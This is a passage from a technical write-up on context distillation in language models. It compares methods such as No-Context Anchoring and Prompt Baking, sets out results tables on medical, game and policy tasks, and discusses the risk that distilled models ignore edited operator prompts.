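A more obvious fix would be to match the student to the teacher separately with and without the prompt. Perfect matches would make the two behaviours identical, but imperfect ones can leave them far apart. For example, the shop's teacher opens with "Thanks" 49% of the time, "Hello" 49% and "Yo" 2%. Suppose the student gives these openings probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 without the prompt, and 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02 with it. Each distribution has a reverse KL of only 0.40 nats from the teacher, but the KL between them is 1.98 nats.

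Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this on the medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy with the context fell to about 66% by step 10, then slowly recovered, and accuracy without it improved more slowly than with any other method. The example above may explain the result, but accuracy curves alone can't confirm it. Three other variants also did worse than No-Context Anchoring. Removing the stop-gradient lost most of the benefit, reverse KL in the second term eventually did worse than having no second term, and pulling the two behaviours towards each other ended with lower accuracy. All these comparisons used the same model and task.

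No-Context Anchoring reduced the harm rate in twelve of the fourteen settings, and the average reduction over all fourteen was 7.2 points. The table shows some of the largest changes and both settings where harm increased.

| Task and student | With context, standard | With context, anchored | Harm, standard | Harm, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3 | 75.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
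| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 61.8 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 50.5 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 65.4 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8 | 53.6 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 | 70.1 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 77.8 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

About two thirds of the total reduction comes from three game settings, where luck affects the harm rate. On the eight sets of medical and safety questions, the average reduction was 4.9 points. Accuracy without the context rose in twelve of the fourteen settings, usually by about a point or less, even though the new term targets the student's behaviour with the context. *AutoMaster* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents, which performed better without skill instructions after fine-tuning with those instructions left in the training input. *P^2O* found the opposite with its prompts,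 so training on one view can affect the other in either direction.

Anchoring hurts performance when the context is still useful. With the context, Qwen3-1.7B won 86.5% of Frozen Lake games after standard training but only 70.1% after anchoring. Anchoring raised its win rate without the context by just 1.1 points. In all four settings where anchoring lowered accuracy with the context, the returned context had been helping the student. The researchers suggest adapting the anchor to how much the student has learned.

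The Frozen Lake result also depends on when training stops. The harm rate under standard training peaked at about 70% around steps 20 to 30 and then fell to 5.6%. With anchoring, it stayed below 30% early on but ended above 5.6%. At step 30, anchoring would have appeared to help. Every setting had only one training seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Why the findings conflict

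The two studies use different baselines for the re-prompted student. Bhargava and colleagues compare it with the original prompted model, while Wang, Chen and colleagues compare it with the same student without the prompt. A re-prompted student can therefore outperform the original prompted model and still do worse than it would without the prompt.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, to follow a long policy without having it in the prompt. Of the three policies, two were decision trees about the contents of a picture, one written as text and the other with example images. The third contained rules for using tools. In each cell, the first score is without the policy in the prompt and the second is with it put back.

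| Training | Text decision tree | Tree with images | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy in prompt) | 13.2 | 5.7 | 21.5 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 17.8 → 10.7 | 14.3 → 15.8 | 54.5 → 42.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 47.1 → 19.0 | 64.5 → 20.9 | 72.2 → 57.0 |
| Full method | 65.9 → 35.2 | 84.7 → 69.9 | 81.1 → 66.8 |

The full method, which isn't context distillation in the strict sense, first trains on the policy text itself and later mixes in attempts written with the policy in the prompt. Putting the policy back lowered the trained model's score in eight of nine comparisons, but the re-prompted model still beat the original prompted model in eight of nine. The original model was easy to beat, though, because it could barely use these policies.

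The choice of baseline explains only part of the conflict. When given the context, only four of the fourteen students trained by Wang, Chen and colleagues did better than the untrained model, which is Prompt Baking's baseline. Two of those four learned from a larger teacher. Some difference between the training recipes must also contribute, and there are several candidates.

Prompt Baking used forward KL, teacher-written responses and a low-rank adapter, while the 2026 study used reverse KL, student-written responses and full fine-tuning. Any of these could explain the different results. For example, an adapter might change the model too little to disrupt how it processes a prompt. But none of the 2026 study's three choices is necessary for harm. The fine-tuned students in the table above learned from written text through an adapter, with the cross-entropy loss that corresponds to forward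 KL, and putting the policy back still hurt them in two of three tests. The three choices could still make the harm worse. The drops were larger after reinforcement learning, which used the student's own attempts and updated all the weights, but those students also had more accuracy to lose.

The type of prompt probably matters too. For instructions like "always sad", a stronger effect counts as a better score, but a medical question has a right answer, which the model can miss if the prompt affects it too strongly. Some of the game advice could also become misleading. The Sokoban context included the winning moves for one board, which may help an untrained model understand the game but distract a trained one on another board. The type of prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two Llama models had the same safety prompt, and putting it back lowered the larger model's accuracy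 by 1.1 points and raised the smaller one's by 3.7.

The most useful next experiment would be to apply Prompt Baking's recipe to Llama-3.2-3B with the medical prompt, where the 2026 study found the clearest harm. If the harm disappeared, researchers could change the KL direction, the source of the responses and the adapter one at a time. If it remained, the prompt or the model would be the more likely cause. Researchers should train each student several times and test it at several checkpoints. Adding an unrelated prompt of the same length would show whether the student reacts to the original prompt in particular or to any extra text.

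### When an operator edits the prompt

Ignoring the restored prompt is convenient only while the prompt stays the same. Suppose the shop distills a prompt that gives a 30-day return period, then shortens the period to 14 days and puts the edited instructions in the prompt. The student should now say 14 days. No-Context Anchoring trains the student to respond the same way with and without the old instructions, which could make it ignore the new ones too. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested only the original contexts, so their results don't show whether this happens.

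Evidence from other training methods suggests that the risk is real. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-32B to follow a business policy without seeing it, then gave it an edited policy in the prompt. The original model completed 53% of tasks when it read the policy. After fine-tuning on correct task runs, the model completed up to 36% under the old policy from memory, but none under a partly edited policy, however much training data it had.

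Adding training on paraphrases, questions and simulated cases about the policy raised success under the partly edited version to between 9% and 25%. When the researchers replaced the whole policy, success never exceeded 8%. The models' IFEval scores stayed close to the original model's throughout, so a general test of instruction following would not have revealed the problem. The results come from a single run.

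The multimodal models did better with edited policies. On the text decision tree, the original model scored 13.2% with the edited policy in its prompt, while the best trained model scored 59.4%. But the original model was already poor at following any such policy, so training could not have made it much worse. A model that ignored the edit would also get credit wherever the old and new rules gave the same answer.

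For most operators, the better goal is a student that stays stable when the original prompt returns but follows an edited one. Training could aim for this directly by including edited prompts $c'$, with the original model reading $c'$ as the teacher:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(y \mid c',x)\,\|\,p_T(y \mid c',x)\big)$$

The shop could generate versions of its instructions with different return periods and train the student to follow whichever one is in the prompt. It would need to test this separately on edits the student had never seen. If the distilled change is an adapter, the shop can more simply remove it, give the edited instructions to the original model, and distill again once the new text is final.
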